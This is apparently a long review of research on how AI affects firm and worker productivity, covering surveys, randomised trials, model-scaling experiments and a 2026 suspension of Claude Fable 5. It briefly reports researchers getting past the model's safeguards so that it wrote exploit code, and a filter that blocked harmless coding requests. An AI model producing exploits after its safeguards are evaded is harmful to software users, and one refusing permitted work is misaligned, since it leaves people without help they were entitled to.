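To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues whose use of AI did not change go from 20 to 24. The developer's output rose to 1.5 times its earlier level and the colleagues' to 1.2 times, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25 times. With this method, He and colleagues estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

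The estimate could be too high. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains since adoption of about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimate could also be too low, because the comparison would miss any gain that AI gave everyone at once, for instance by reviewing all the company's code automatically.

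Splitting work into smaller pieces to meet the target doesn't explain the increase, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. The order to double output had little effect by itself. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and then kept growing with further use.

Among developers at one company with the same unlimited AI tools, the heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may use AI more because they have more to do, so AI may not have caused all of this difference. The gain was 44% in newer parts of the codebase and 12% in parts from before 2022, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Old code seems to limit the benefit.

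He and colleagues also looked for an effect of better models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study, but developers who used AI did not pull further ahead of those who didn't after any of these releases. This is weak evidence against the importance of the newest models, since only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, and the records don't show which model anyone used. The share of pull requests labelled as AI-written climbed fastest after Opus 4.5 came out. If a better model persuaded people to use AI more, the gain would appear in the study as an effect of using AI, not of the better model.

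The company's extra output strained its code review. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and many of those reviews were approvals without a comment. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Human review was a weak link of the kind Jones describes, and the company got around it partly by checking less carefully. The share of changes it later reversed stayed flat, so there was no obvious damage by April 2026, though flaws in code can take years to surface.

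Monthly spending on one of the AI tools also rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, so the cost per pull request went up more than tenfold. Nobody measured whether the company's products improved or whether it sold more of them. Pull requests, like the broker's drafts, are closer to intermediate work than to final output such as the broker's policies.

### Early losses in American factories

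AI can also make a firm less productive for a while, and manufacturing data show this more directly than the J-curve estimates from stock prices. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) linked Census surveys of AI use in 2017 and 2021 to plants' and firms' production records. The AI predated ChatGPT and included tools such as cameras that spot defects and software that predicts machine failures. About 23% of plants used some of it in 2021.

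Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, even after controlling for many other differences between plants. To estimate the causal effect, the researchers used whether a lack of AI expertise had held a plant back. This gave a loss of about 44%, which they say applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting. Even for those businesses, a loss that large is hard to accept, because a lack of AI expertise could affect productivity in other ways.

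The losses seem real and not just the result of uncounted investment. McElheran and colleagues also found that plants using AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. A plant that piles up half-finished goods is usually having trouble coordinating production.

Older plants lost the most total factor productivity, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices. McElheran and colleagues describe a car plant from earlier research where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve the line. Software that monitors the line might make such a system look unnecessary before the software can do the same job. A firm can therefore lose some of its capacity to adopt AI while adopting it.

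Early adopters of AI that survived went on to grow faster. Among younger plants, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, the same increase was associated with 0.8% more employment growth over four years in which the whole sector shrank by 1.5%. These figures exclude firms that failed, so the average return to adopting AI was lower than they suggest.

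Yu and colleagues found a similar J-curve in the profit margins of S&P 500 companies as they moved from no AI to deep adoption, but no link with revenue per employee or investment. Many of the deepest adopters are technology companies, including Meta, whose high margins have many other causes. Neither study shows how long the dip would last with chatbots or AI agents, which usually need fewer changes to machinery than factory systems do.

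### Why industries seem to gain when firms do not

National statistics appear to conflict with what the executives reported. Bick and colleagues compared growth in output per worker across industries in 29 European countries. Where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher, productivity grew by an extra 2 to 5 percentage points in total over periods ending in 2024. In the United States, where the share of workers using AI was 10 points higher, an industry's productivity grew by an extra 3.7 points between 2019 and 2025, relative to its earlier trend. There was no such link in Europe between 2015 and 2019, which suggests that the industries now using more AI were not already growing faster.

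These figures are too large to be mainly the effect of AI. If 10 more firms in every 100 adopt AI and the industry's productivity rises by 2% to 5%, each adopter must have become 20% to 50% more productive. Even if adopters are twice as big as other firms, each must have gained 10% to 25%. The American figure implies a gain of 37% for every worker who uses AI. If the 43% of workers who use it had all gained that much, AI would already have raised the output of the whole workforce by about 16%.

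Workers report far smaller gains. When Bick and colleagues asked how many extra hours people would have needed without AI, the answers added up to 2.3% of all working hours in the United States and between 1.0% and 1.8% in the European countries. Most of the industry pattern must then come from something else that AI-using industries share, such as heavy spending on software or better recovery after the pandemic. The timing also supports this explanation, because the European adoption figures date from 2025, after the growth they are supposed to explain, and industries that were already doing well could better afford to experiment. The European link for 2019 to 2024 also stops being statistically significant when the researchers leave out utilities, where output is erratic.

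The rest of the evidence is consistent once the industry figures are reduced to a plausible size. American workers save about 2% of their time, but some of that time goes into work that doesn't raise sales, and finance executives implied a revenue-based gain of only 0.6% for 2025. That gain is too small for most executives to notice, because it is spread over thousands of firms, most of which gained nothing and a few of which gained several per cent.

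Effects of this size are also hard to find in economy-wide productivity. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues, who completed most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that most of the pickup began before generative AI spread and that AI has contributed little so far. They expect large and lasting effects eventually.

Almost none of these data cover the models that firms can buy now. The executive surveys ended in January 2026, the worker survey in February and the software company's records in April, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The data show that most firms had gained little from the models of 2025, but do not establish whether the models were too weak or the firms too slow to adopt them. Executives forecast that the revenue-based gain would triple in 2026, and the explanation depends on which firms gain. If the gains appear mainly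 at firms that had already reorganised by 2025, they are probably delayed returns on that reorganisation. If firms that changed only the model gain just as much, the earlier models' capability was what limited gains.

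## Randomised trials of AI in firms

Randomised trials avoid the main weakness of surveys. One recent trial covers half of the four-group experiment, because it gave every firm the same frontier models and varied only what the firms learned about using them.

### Showing start-ups where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes a trial with 515 start-ups that joined an online programme run by the business school INSEAD in the autumn of 2025. The researchers wanted to test what they call the mapping problem, which is that a firm has to discover which parts of its work AI can improve and how to rearrange the work around it. The best uses differ from firm to firm, so a firm can't find them just by buying the tool.

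Every start-up got about $25,000 worth of credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, and three hours of technical training a week, according to Buteau's summary of the paper in *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. The researchers randomly assigned 255 start-ups to one weekly one-hour workshop and 260 to another. The control workshop taught standard topics, such as how to define a target customer. The other showed founders how companies had reorganised around AI. In one example, a single product manager at Gamma, which makes presentation software, could release new features without an engineering team. In another, FazeShift had automated all eight steps of collecting payment from customers.

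An hour a week of examples seems to have made a large difference within about ten weeks:

| Outcome | Control firms | Firms shown the examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses found | about 6 | about 9 |
| Acquired paying customers | about 61% | about 72% |
| Outside investment sought | about $560,000 | about $340,000 |
| Tasks completed (control = 100) | 100 | 112 |
| Revenue (control = 1) | 1 | 1.9 |

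Buteau gives the first three differences as both amounts and percentages, which together imply the levels in the table. Demand for staff was the same in both groups.

Both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales messages. The extra uses were mostly in product development and strategy, and some start-ups automated a whole chain of work. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services company that replaced its dispatcher, scheduler, bookkeeper and collections staff with a sequence of AI modules. Automating every step avoids leaving a weak link in the middle.

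This trial is the best available evidence that firms with equal access to frontier models can get very different results. The control firms had the models, money and technical training, but found about a third fewer uses for AI than the treated firms. The trial doesn't show that access is unimportant. The treated firms gained by using frontier models for more of their work, and the workshop might have helped them much less if they had a weaker model, which the trial didn't test.

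### Doubts about the revenue figure

The near-doubling of revenue deserves the most caution. The largest gains were at the 90th percentile and above, so a typical start-up's revenue may have changed little. The sums were also small. One start-up in the trial went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers, and at that size one or two contracts can greatly change the figures.

The trial's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), lists three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the start-up was still operating six months after the programme. Revenue is on a longer list of secondary outcomes. The paper is dated 30 March 2026, before the six months had passed, so the survival result was not yet available.

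Kim and colleagues also estimate that each extra AI use raised revenue by 26%. Compounded over 2.7 extra uses, that gives a factor of about 1.9, which is the workshops' whole effect on revenue. The estimate isn't separate evidence, because the method assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by adding AI uses and divides the total effect among them. But the founders also spent several hours studying successful companies, and may have picked up ideas about pricing or strategy that had little to do with AI.

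The fall in the investment founders wanted could have a similar explanation. The figure is the amount they said they hoped to raise, not what they spent. Ranger, one of the example companies, had put off raising venture capital by automating its service. Founders who heard that story may have lowered their targets because raising less now seemed clever.

The count of AI uses has a different weakness, because control founders may have left out more of their uses than treated founders did. Founders reported their own uses each week, and two people independently checked every entry for validity and repetition. Those checks would catch an invented use but not an unreported one. Treated founders had spent weeks learning to notice such uses, and the programme had explicitly encouraged them to find more. Uneven reporting is less likely to explain the results on customers, since a founder knows whether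 anyone has paid.

The trial did not measure the quality of the work. *The Mapping Problem*, a blogger's AI-assisted notes on the paper, cites a start-up that replaced its part-time designer with AI. If no one checks the designs, mistakes may reach customers, and ten weeks is too short to see the consequences.

Established firms may also respond differently, and Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, warns against using the results to predict how they would respond. A founder with three colleagues can change how the company works over a weekend, while an insurance broker with a hundred employees would have to retrain people, move some to new jobs and persuade the rest. Young firms also gained most from cloud computing, probably for the same reason.

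*The Mapping Problem* reports that the firms already ahead did not gain most from the workshops, as they should have if general management skill had been the obstacle. Neither did firms with technical founders, and the highest earners at the end were not simply those that had started with the highest earnings. This suggests that the founders lacked knowledge, much as the Indian mill owners did, and knowledge is cheaper to supply than skill. But every founder had already won a place in a programme for fast-growing start-ups, so even the weakest may have been better than most at using what they learned.

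### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

A trial in Kenya gave much weaker businesses a model but very little help. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes the trial, which recruited 640 small business owners in 2023, including farmers and sellers of food and clothes. Their average profit was about 19,600 shillings a month, or roughly $140. A random half got an AI adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They could ask it anything about their business, and it replied with three to five suggestions. The other half got links to standard training guides.

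Four surveys over the following months showed no clear average effect on revenue or profit. But businesses that had performed below the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while those above the median may have done more than 15% better.

The evidence that the AI adviser hurt weak businesses is stronger than the evidence that it helped strong ones. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Otis and colleagues found a 2% chance of seeing a loss that large if the adviser had no effect on weak businesses. The equivalent figure for the strong businesses' gain was 9%, above the usual 5% threshold. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Owners who already used ChatGPT every week, about a third of the total, didn't respond clearly differently from the others, so inexperience with chatbots doesn't explain the pattern.

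The weak businesses didn't ask worse questions either. Among those who used the adviser, the median weak performer sent nine messages and the median strong performer eight, on similar topics. Both groups received a median of 15 pieces of advice, but they followed different suggestions. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains that everyone got some generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and some that suited the particular business. Weak performers tended to act on the generic ones, which cost them money and brought in few customers. Strong performers picked out the tailored ones. For example, the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner started selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

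Owners' survey answers about what they had changed fit this account. Among weak performers, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was about 12 points higher for those with the adviser. Strong performers with the adviser used more unusual words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", which suggests more specific ideas.

In the control group, 55% of strong performers mentioned discounts or advertising, a higher share than among weak performers. The adviser therefore pushed weak businesses towards something that successful ones already did more often. Discounts may ruin a shop without healthy margins but do no harm to one that has them, or the losses may have come from some other change that the owners didn't describe. The explanation is less certain than the effect because a lottery decided who got the adviser, but the owners decided which suggestions to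 follow.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a better model might give fewer bad suggestions. The adviser had instructions to ask about the business first, but it never saw the accounts. A current model could read a shop's sales records and work out that a discount would wipe out the profit. But Rembrand Koning, who worked on both the Kenyan and the start-up trials, predicted exactly the same results from GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus in an interview for EO's *How Top 1% AI-Native Organizations Actually Make Money*. He thinks the results depend on people's judgement about where to use AI. Nobody has repeated the trial to test his prediction.

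### Weak workers and weak firms

Studies of individual workers usually find the opposite pattern. In the best known, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support staff at a large company. A tool based on GPT-3-era models suggested replies to agents during customer chats. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting, which is a weaker design than random assignment. Productivity rose by 15% on average and by 34% among novices, according to AI Native Landscape's online summary, *Generative AI at Work*. Earlier studies had also found larger gains for less skilled workers, according to notes on the published paper, *Generative AI at work*.

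The data are from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT had much effect on anyone's job, so the percentages are out of date, but the mechanism may still hold. The tool passed on what the best agents did, so novices had more to learn from it than the best agents had.

An open-ended AI adviser depends on judgement that weak workers lack and that a narrow tool can partly replace. The support agents' company had already decided what their job was, which tool would help and what counted as a good reply. Agents could use most suggestions as they stood and see at once whether the customer was satisfied. A Kenyan shopkeeper had to decide what was wrong with the business, choose among suggestions that ranged from good to harmful, and then wait weeks for a result that the weather or a competitor could also have caused.

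AI can therefore narrow the gaps between workers inside a firm while widening the gaps between firms. Suppose a well-run insurance broker has an experienced clerk who drafts ten quotes a day and a novice who drafts six. After the broker installs a tool that suggests wording from its best past quotes, the novice drafts nine. At a badly run broker, the experienced clerk drafts eight and the novice four. That broker buys the same AI subscription but never connects it to anything, so both clerks draft as many quotes as before.

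| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between clerks at the well-run broker | 4 quotes | 1 quote |
| Average per clerk, well-run broker | 8 quotes | 9.5 quotes |
| Average per clerk, badly run broker | 6 quotes | 6 quotes |
| Gap between the two brokers | 2 quotes | 3.5 quotes |

Both findings are then true at once, and a study of clerks at the well-run broker would report that AI is an equaliser.

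The gap between firms doesn't have to widen. Laggard firms probably employ more novices, so they could gain more from such a tool if they installed it properly. Part of the obstacle is that if the tool learns from a firm's own best staff, a firm with no outstanding staff gets a worse tool. A software company could avoid this problem by training one tool on the records of many brokers, which would in effect let a badly run broker pay to use its competitors' know-how.

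Online marketplaces can adopt AI on behalf of their sellers. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) covers randomised experiments on a retail platform that connects hundreds of thousands of mostly small sellers with buyers in more than 100 countries. The platform's own engineers built AI into several parts of the business and tested each addition against the existing version. The combined gain was modest, equivalent to about 6% of the recent growth in revenue per user across global e-commerce. But the sellers shared in it without having to reorganise anything, because a large, well-run company decided which steps to improve and made the changes itself.

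### Managers who can slow adoption

Founders and shopkeepers can act on an idea the same day, but in larger firms the decision often rests with middle managers, who may have reasons to hold back. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues tested how information changes managers' plans in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (2025). In November 2025 they randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three two-minute videos. One summarised research showing that AI raises productivity, another summarised research on the jobs it may displace, and the third, a control, gave neutral facts about AI companies.

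The video about productivity had no significant average effect on managers' willingness to promote AI. Most of these managers needed no persuading, since more than 70% already felt positive about AI and about three quarters had teams that used it every week. The video did increase willingness among managers whose teams used AI little or whose executives gave it little support.

Managers who watched the video about jobs scored 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower than the control group on their intention to adopt or promote AI. About two thirds of them fell below the control group's average, compared with half of the control group itself. They also scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower on their plans to hire or keep staff. The video therefore made managers more cautious about both AI and staffing, rather than leading them to favour one over the other. The pullback was largest among those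 who had been planning to hire.

The experiment measured intentions a few minutes after a video, and a manager's plans may change a month later, once there is a budget to meet. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The participants came from an online panel whose members are more comfortable with technology than most managers. Still, the result resembles what happened in Sialkot, where cutters who stood to lose pay told their employers that the new die was no good. Managers have a lot of control over what executives hear about a tool. If they come to see it as a threat to their teams, the firm may hardly use it, even with frontier access and an enthusiastic chief executive.

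Telling managers that AI raises productivity had almost no effect, while showing founders in the start-up trial how particular companies had used it changed what they did. This contrast is useful for anyone trying to speed up adoption, although the groups and outcomes were too different for a strict comparison. The Indian trial's results were consistent with this.

### Newer trials in small firms

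The Kenyan trial is the most direct test of AI in weak firms, but its model is the most obviously out of date. Trials now under way should show whether a newer adviser does better. Anderson et al. (2026), in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, randomly gave half of a group of entrepreneurs in Kampala a customised model. It is meant to help owners understand their customers and increase demand, a narrower purpose than the Kenyan adviser's. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, is running another trial with a chatbot that answers spoken questions in Kiswahili. Some business owners get the chatbot alone for six months, and others also get digital lessons on credit and on using mobile phones for business. Comparing the two groups will show whether the lessons make the chatbot more useful. Results are due in 2027.

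Another approach is to have the AI do more of the follow-up. MAIA's *AI business coaching* describes a WhatsApp coach that has reached more than 13,600 entrepreneurs, mainly in Latin America. It keeps a profile of each business, suggests one change a week, prepares materials such as price calculations or a sign for the door, and checks within a day whether the owner acted. This is closer to the practical help that worked in the Indian mills than to the advice whose effects mostly faded.

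MAIA's results look encouraging, but there was no control group. In an independent evaluation of 102 Colombian coffee farmers, 55% said they had made changes MAIA recommended, and the share with a registered business rose from 2% to 17%, though some would have registered anyway. Users also reported an average sales gain of about $11 a month, but only 239 people, fewer than 2% of those reached, answered that question, and satisfied users are more likely to reply.

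David Holtz, one of the Kenyan trial's researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can also help owners judge AI advice. He estimated that the AI adviser cost only a few dollars per person once built. Even a few hours of a coach's time would probably cost more, so helping owners judge the advice would be more expensive than providing it.

If weak businesses in Kampala also lose money, Koning's prediction will look much stronger. If they gain, the reason could be a better model or the narrower job it was given. Only a trial that gives similar firms different models could show which.

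## What happens when people gain or lose a better model

The closest evidence to that trial comes from individual workers instead of firms. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two experiments that gave similar workers different models. The US government also created an accidental experiment in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic's best model off the market for 19 days. Merali's experiments and the government's order both show how much people gain from a better model when they already have a decent one, which is roughly what they would lose if frontier models were restricted.

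### Giving similar workers different models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators online. Each translated six short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They translated the first text unaided, and the rest either with one of 13 models, assigned at random, or with none. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them.

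Translators with any model took about 31% less time than those without one, or seven minutes a text instead of ten. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute cut the time they took by 12.3% and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Slower translators gained about four times as much from the extra compute as faster ones did.

Translation suits AI unusually well, so a second trial tested it on harder office work. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, using a screening test that rejected about 90% of applicants. They did tasks from their own field that took 26 minutes on average, such as evaluating a vendor's contract or analysing a marketing test. Again, each person had one of 13 models or none. Each finished task paid $15, or $30 if an expert graded it at least 5 out of 7.

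| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Any model instead of none | 81% higher base earnings per minute |
| A model released one year later | 8% less time per task |
| A model with ten times the training compute | 6.3% less time per task |

Taken at face value, having any model was worth about as much as seven years of model progress. Base earnings per minute exclude the bonus, so they rise only when people finish faster. Earning 81% more per minute is equivalent to doing each task in 45% less time, and model progress that cuts task time by 8% a year would take seven years to save that much.

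The 81% figure is fragile, though. The average time per task fell by about 100 seconds out of 1,600, a drop that could be due to chance. Earnings per minute can rise a lot while average time hardly changes, because a few very fast workers pull up the average. For example, if two people each take 25 minutes over a $15 task, they each earn $0.60 a minute. If one takes 8 minutes with AI and the other takes 38, their average time falls by 8%, but their average earnings rise to $1.13 a minute, nearly 90% more. The 81% also depends on a statistical adjustment for profession and task. Without it, the workers with AI earned 50% more than the control group.

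The gain from newer models is uncertain too. To estimate the 8%, Merali treated the workers without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, so part of the 8% reflects the difference between having AI and not having it. The estimate for training compute avoids this problem because it compares only people who had a model, but its margin of error for a tenfold increase in compute runs from 16% less time to 6% more. The translation trial is better evidence that a stronger model makes people faster.

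### People who made good answers worse

Merali also had experts grade answers that the models wrote on their own, for tasks that needed only analysis and writing. Grades rose by about half a point out of 7 for each tenfold increase in compute. The best models scored above 6, while people working without AI averaged 3.5.

People working with AI scored about 4.35 on average, whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' drafts, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 on their own, but lowered the quality of the strongest models' drafts, which scored 5 to 6. Most people with a top model would probably have earned the bonus by submitting its answer unchanged.

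In this case, adoption capacity limited the gain from a better model because workers didn't know when to leave its draft alone. A firm could teach them this, or change the process so that they only checked facts. Generalising from this example would be risky, since the tasks were short and all the information was supplied. Epoch AI found that even the best models of November 2026 fell short of its standard on its own staff's work, so using their answers unedited there would have been a mistake.

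People in the trial also used the models through a plain chat window with few tools, which probably explains why they gained little on tasks such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Current AI agents do these steps themselves, so the trial may understate how much a newer model helps with such tasks.

### From 8% a year to 20% in a decade

Merali used these results to forecast that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The calculation uses Acemoglu's framework. AI can help with 19.9% of tasks, and labour makes up 57% of their cost, so the affected work is 11.3% of all costs. People with AI start out 81.3% more productive at it. The time per task then falls by 8% a year, so after five years, the middle of the decade, a task takes 66% as long as it does with the 2025 models. Workers would then be 1.813 ÷ 0.66, or 2.75 times, as productive as without AI,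 a rise of 175%:

gain = 0.199 × 0.57 × 1.751 = 19.9%

The translation trial had given 6.9% by a similar method. The 20% depends heavily on its assumptions, as changing them one at a time shows:

| Change to the calculation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 19.9% |
| Models stop improving after 2025 | 9.2% |
| Use the share of cost saved, 64%, instead of the rise in productivity, 175% | 7.2% |
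| Firms use AI well on only a quarter of the suitable tasks | 5.0% |

The switch to cost savings looks like a correction, because s in Acemoglu's formula is a share of cost and can't exceed 100%. If AI did all the affected work for free, firms would save 11.3% of their costs. Reaching 20% would require customers to buy far more of whatever became cheaper, which the calculation doesn't model.

With cost savings in the formula, the 2025 models would give a gain of 5.1%, and five more years of progress would raise it to 7.2%. That progress would add about 2 percentage points if firms used AI on every suitable task, but only half a point if they used it on a quarter of them. With those better models, raising adoption from a quarter of suitable tasks to all of them would add more than 5 points. These figures don't account for the possibility that better models may encourage adoption or do new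 kinds of work. Merali also leaves out AI's effect on research, which could make the true gain much larger.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order also covered Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

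Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, as it told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several weaker models and reported that they could do the same. It still trained a stricter filter against the technique (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

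The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security weaknesses itself, help write standards for later models and report malicious use to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Some observers now describe the result as a de facto licensing system.

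The suspension was a rare chance to measure the value of frontier access. People who use the newest model usually differ from those who don't, and they often save their hardest work for it. This time the same people lost the model overnight, for reasons unrelated to their work, and got it back less than three weeks later.

### What happened to programmers' work

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed programmers through the suspension using public records on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anthropic's coding tool can add a line to each pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua found 297 developers whose pull requests named Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next-best model, but never Fable 5.

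Almost everyone in the first group stopped using Fable 5 within a day. The share of their pull requests naming it fell from 82% to under 1%, and most of the others then named Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, Opus 4.8 had scored 69.2%, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. If that gap mattered in daily work, the developers should have finished less during the suspension.

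Hua measured the share of pull requests merged into the project within seven days. The estimate compares each developer with their own record at other times and removes changes that affected all developers on the same day. Hua also compared developers' work in the weeks before and after they switched to a new model in Anthropic's ordinary upgrades between February and September 2026.

| Outcome | Effect of the better model | 95% confidence interval |
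|---|---|---|
| Merged within a week, with Fable 5 compared with the suspension | +1.4 points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within a week, after an upgrade | −0.9 points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Pull requests merged per week, after an upgrade | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |
| Failed an automated check, after an upgrade | +0.3 points | −1.4 to +2.0 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. The main upgrade estimate pools five upgrades, and the merge rate fell slightly after all five, though each new model had scored higher on SWE-Bench Pro than the one it replaced. Records from the software company that set out to double its output also show that developers using AI did not pull further ahead after new models came out.

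Developers also didn't rush back when Fable 5 returned. It was named in only 27% of the affected group's pull requests in the first two weeks of July. They may have found Opus 4.8 good enough, but Anthropic had also made Fable 5 less convenient. Until 7 July subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to buy credits to use it. The stricter filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5, on the day the government lifted the controls.

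### What the merge rate misses

The merge rate had little room to rise. Before the upgrades, developers merged 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, and 84% of developers merged all of theirs. During the suspension, the affected group merged about 92%. A gain of 1.4 points would have eliminated about a sixth of the 8% that weren't merged, and a gain of 4.3 points, the top of the range, about half. The data therefore can't rule out that a small gain in the merge rate would mean noticeably fewer failures.

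Developers on these projects also merge code with little review from others. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that developers had merged their own code in 95% of the merged requests, and that 90% of the sample had no approval from another account. The typical pull request was merged less than half an hour after it was opened. A merge therefore shows only that the developer was satisfied with the code. If Fable 5's advantage is that its code survives careful review, these records would not show that advantage.

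Counting merged pull requests would also miss a shift to harder or larger work. If a developer asks Opus 4.8 to add a button to a website and Fable 5 to rebuild the payment system, each job produces one merged pull request. Hua looked for signs of such a shift, such as longer descriptions or more new features, and found none after the upgrades. Pull requests that named Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines of code than the same developers' other work, but that difference could be due to chance.

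The merge rate also doesn't measure time saved, so it wouldn't change if a better model let someone finish by three o'clock instead of five. Extra output might show up in the number of pull requests, but Hua's estimate of that change is imprecise, ranging from −4.9% to +10.2%. Merali's 8% reduction in time per year would be little more than 1% for an upgrade that comes two months after the last one, which is well within that range. The two studies therefore don't conflict, even though one reports a gain and the other doesn't.

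Hua's sample is also small. Most developers don't include the line that names the model, so the suspension estimate depends on about 7% of the affected group's pull requests. When Hua repeated the analysis on all of the group's work, the estimate fell to 0.5 points, but Fable 5 had helped with little of that work. One version of the analysis, which counted each developer equally instead of each pull request, found a significant gain of 3.6 points, but one such result among dozens of versions is not surprising. All the data come from public projects, whereas companies usually keep their code private and review it more strictly.

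The length of the suspension is a bigger limitation. The developers had used Fable 5 for three days when they lost it, so they had not built anything around it. A firm that had spent six months reorganising around a model would lose much more. The replacement scored much lower but was only 12 days older than Fable 5, whereas a year without new models would leave a firm several upgrades behind.

Hua thinks the better model made little difference because developers mostly delegate work that the older model could already do. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, which Hua cites, more than half could fully delegate only 0% to 20% of their work. If so, capability beyond Opus 4.8 added little in June because developers weren't delegating work that needed it. But people tend to hand over harder jobs once they trust a model, and that takes longer than three days. The study shows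 that briefly losing the best model has little effect on everyday coding when the next-best one remains. It provides much weaker evidence about long restrictions or jobs that only the newest models can do.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In an earlier suspension, people in Italy lost access to ChatGPT altogether. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked the chatbot there until 28 April. Several groups of economists used the ban to measure what people lost, and their results differed.

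David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers on GitHub in Italy with those in other European countries. In their first paper, in 2023, they reported that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT ban, then recovered as people found ways around the block. In a later paper with a much larger sample, they found no change in experienced developers' overall output, as Hua notes, and a short-term rise in the output of less experienced ones. In a 2025 study of the same ban, Sardar Bonabi and colleagues estimated that access to ChatGPT raised developers' productivity by about 6%.

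Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of developers and comparison countries. Italians could also easily evade the ban with software that hid their location, and GitHub's own AI assistant stayed available. A small average effect could therefore mean that ChatGPT was of little use or that many Italians kept using it.

Investors seem to have expected larger losses. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues compared Italian companies whose work was more and less exposed to generative AI. The shares of the more exposed companies did about 9% worse during the ban, and the losses were larger at small and young companies. These companies have less money to build alternatives, and they gained most from cloud computing. But small companies' shares are volatile, and a month is too short to tell whether investors expected lasting losses or were nervous about further regulation.

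Share prices since then also link AI's value to heavy use of closed models. *AI Premium*, a 2026 working paper, examined companies whose shares tend to rise when AI use rises. Buying the most sensitive shares and selling the least sensitive ones earned about 0.64% a week. The extra return was large for shares that moved with use of closed models, use by paying customers and long prompts, but not for those that moved with casual use or use of open-weight models. Investors may be right that intensive use of the best models is the most profitable. But extra returns can also compensate for risk, so they don't prove that these companies get more done with AI.

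### What buyers pay for better models

Firms' choices between models show how much they value capability. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied two marketplaces where businesses buy access to models by the token: OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies, and Microsoft's Azure. They measured each model's capability with the Artificial Analysis index, scored from 0 to 1.

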